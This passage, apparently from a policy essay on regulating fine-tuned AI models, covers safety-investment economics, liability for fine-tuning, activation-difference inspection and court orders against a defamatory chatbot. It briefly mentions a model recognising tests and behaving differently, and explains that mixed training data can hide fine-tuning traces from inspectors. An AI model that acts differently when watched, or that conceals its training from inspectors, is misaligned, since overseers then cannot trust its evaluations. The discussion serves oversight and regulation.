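$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where *G* is the generalist, *D* is the specialist, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the firms' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs a firm more than the last.

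Suppose *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each firm chooses to add 0.25 units of safety, so the product has 0.50 units in total. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to three possible rules, keeping the split equal.

| Rule | Safety the generalist provides | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
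| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.49, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach that level even if it starts from nothing. The generalist therefore stops investing in safety. It loses 0.005 in revenue but saves more than ten times as much in costs. The specialist does nearly twice as much work as before, for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe. A weaker minimum of 0.40 would do more harm, reducing safety by a fifth. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue if it stopped investing, so the rule would change nothing.

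Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. In their example, the firms renegotiate after the regulator announces the rule. The generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and final safety again falls to 0.49.

Rules on both firms can leave everyone better off. In the last row, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms would not reach this result on their own, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it promised. A rule makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

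This argument is mathematical, and nobody has measured the effect in a real market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) built a rival model in which several downstream firms compete, and found no backfiring. In this model, accidents become less likely as firms train on more safety data, and each downstream firm adds to the provider's safety work until it reaches the level that suits its own business. A required minimum therefore has no effect if it is below that level, but improves safety if it is above it. An overly strict rule can still lead firms not to use AI, or drive the provider out of the market.

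The two analyses differ on how a downstream firm responds when the original model becomes less safe. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the firm adds the same amount of safety however safe the original model is, unless a rule forces it to add more. In Tsoy's, firms aim for a fixed total level of safety. A hospital with a reputation to protect might behave like Tsoy's firms, but a two-person start-up might not notice the change. Tsoy's analysis assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Even so, both analyses give a regulator reasons to put some duty on the company that made the original model. In Tsoy's, that company may invest too little in safety because its customers get some of the benefit without fully paying for it.

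### Responsibility for someone else's model

Williams and colleagues also recommend that governments start with the original developer, requiring it to consider how others might modify its model, test some of those changes, and add safeguards where feasible. They advise governments to publish voluntary guidance for downstream developers and watch for harm before imposing duties on them.

A possible later scheme would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already covers. They would have to register if they knowingly weakened its safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might have become unacceptable. They would then have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it. Most small firms would not have to register, but the scheme could miss a firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless data and never checks whether they still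 work.

Rules for the original developer also have gaps. For example, a developer cannot practically check who uses its model once it has published the weights. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. If the law made developers responsible for every modification, they might ban modifications altogether, which would strengthen the biggest companies.

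Lawsuits could fill some of these gaps. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, and the model then tells a patient with high blood pressure to double her dose of ibuprofen. She could argue that the clinic failed to take reasonable care, but she would struggle to prove that fine-tuning caused the bad advice. An expert could help by asking the original model and the clinic's version the same question 1,000 times each. If the original gave dangerous advice in 1% of its answers and the clinic's version in 20%, most of the risk would have come from the clinic's training.

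Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang would base liability on what each firm could control, impose a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, and establish separate liability for the data. Firms would have to disclose risks and keep records, and they would be liable for new capabilities they should have foreseen.

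The clinic would probably lose under this standard. Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the clinic should have tested for it. The records would also help the patient, who would need to know which model the clinic had started from to compare the two versions. According to Zhang, China's rules provide a basis for this kind of liability but do not specify how to assign it between the original developer and the firm that fine-tuned the model.

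### What an inspector can verify

Even a well-aimed rule needs someone to check that companies follow it. An inspector can ask for training records and compare the reported computing with the company's bills, but neither check shows how the model behaves. The inspector can test the model's answers, although the model may have learned to recognise the test and respond differently. An inspector with access to the weights before and after fine-tuning can also look for changes inside the model.

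Minder, Dumas and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and recorded their internal activity for the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

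where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the activity in a middle layer. They then translated this difference into related words. They also added a stronger version of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model was writing. After this treatment, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

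The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. This method could help an inspector find training that a company had not disclosed, such as training on a dataset that favours one political party.

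It is much weaker evidence that a company has obeyed an order. The agent scored highly for detail on only 30% of the models, and knowing the subject of the training does not show whether the training worked. A trace of the surgeon's name might mean that the company had trained the model either to stop defaming her or to defame her more convincingly.

The absence of a trace is even weaker evidence. Training in the style of an ordinary chatbot left little or no trace, and mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data stopped the agents from reliably identifying the aim. Careful developers often mix their data to limit side effects, so careful fine-tuning might leave less evidence than careless fine-tuning. The models tested were also small, with at most 32 billion weights. An inspector could use the method to decide what to investigate, but would still have to test the model's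 answers to judge compliance.

### A court order to stop defaming someone

If the surgeon wins her case over the false malpractice claim, the company could use a filter or more fine-tuning to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

| | Filter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Hours for a blocked name, longer for a classifier | Probably weeks, including tests |
| Indirect references to her | Easy to miss | Training can cover some of them |
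| Likely mistakes | Blocking true answers about her or someone with the same name | Making the model evasive about other surgeons |
| What the court can check | The code, the places where it runs, and test results | Test results and training records |
| Where it works | Products in which the company installs it | Every copy of the new weights |
| When a new model arrives | The company can reuse it after a test | The company has to test again and may have to retrain |

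A better filter than one that blocks the surgeon's name would look for her name first, then use a classifier to judge whether the answer accuses her of malpractice, and replace the answer only if it does. The expert could test this filter with 500 versions of the false claim and 500 true statements about her. The test should also include statements about another surgeon with the same name who did lose a licence, because patients need to know about that loss.

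The breadth of the filter could also matter legally. American courts disagree about whether a judge can forbid someone from repeating a defamatory statement. California's Supreme Court allowed a narrow ban after a trial in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), while the Texas Supreme Court rejected a ban on future speech in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014). An order to block every answer that names the surgeon would be harder to defend in either state than one limited to the false claim.

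Fine-tuning avoids a blanket block, but the company cannot prove that the claim will never return. If an expert asks 3,000 varied questions and sees no false answers, the court can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 0.1%. If 2,000 people a month ask about the surgeon, there could still be up to two false answers a month. A filter that caught 95% of those would cut this to about one every ten months, provided that it worked as well on the unusual answers that got past the fine-tuning.

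The judge should therefore specify the result and how to prove it, but leave the technique to the company. The order could give the company two days to stop the claim in every product, including voice features and the service it sells to other developers. It could allow another 60 days for an independent expert to confirm that the false answers were below an agreed rate and that true answers still got through. The company would have to repeat the test before releasing each new model. It would probably install a filter to meet the first deadline and fine-tune the model to meet the second, much as China's measures require providers to stop illegal output before correcting the model.

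An order that only required the company to fine-tune the model would leave the surgeon unprotected during training, and the company could obey it without fixing the problem. But if the order banned the chatbot from ever repeating the claim, one stray answer would put the company in contempt of court, however careful the company had been.

If other firms have already downloaded the model's weights, the surgeon could ask them to add a filter or install the corrected version, but she might have to sue each one that refused.
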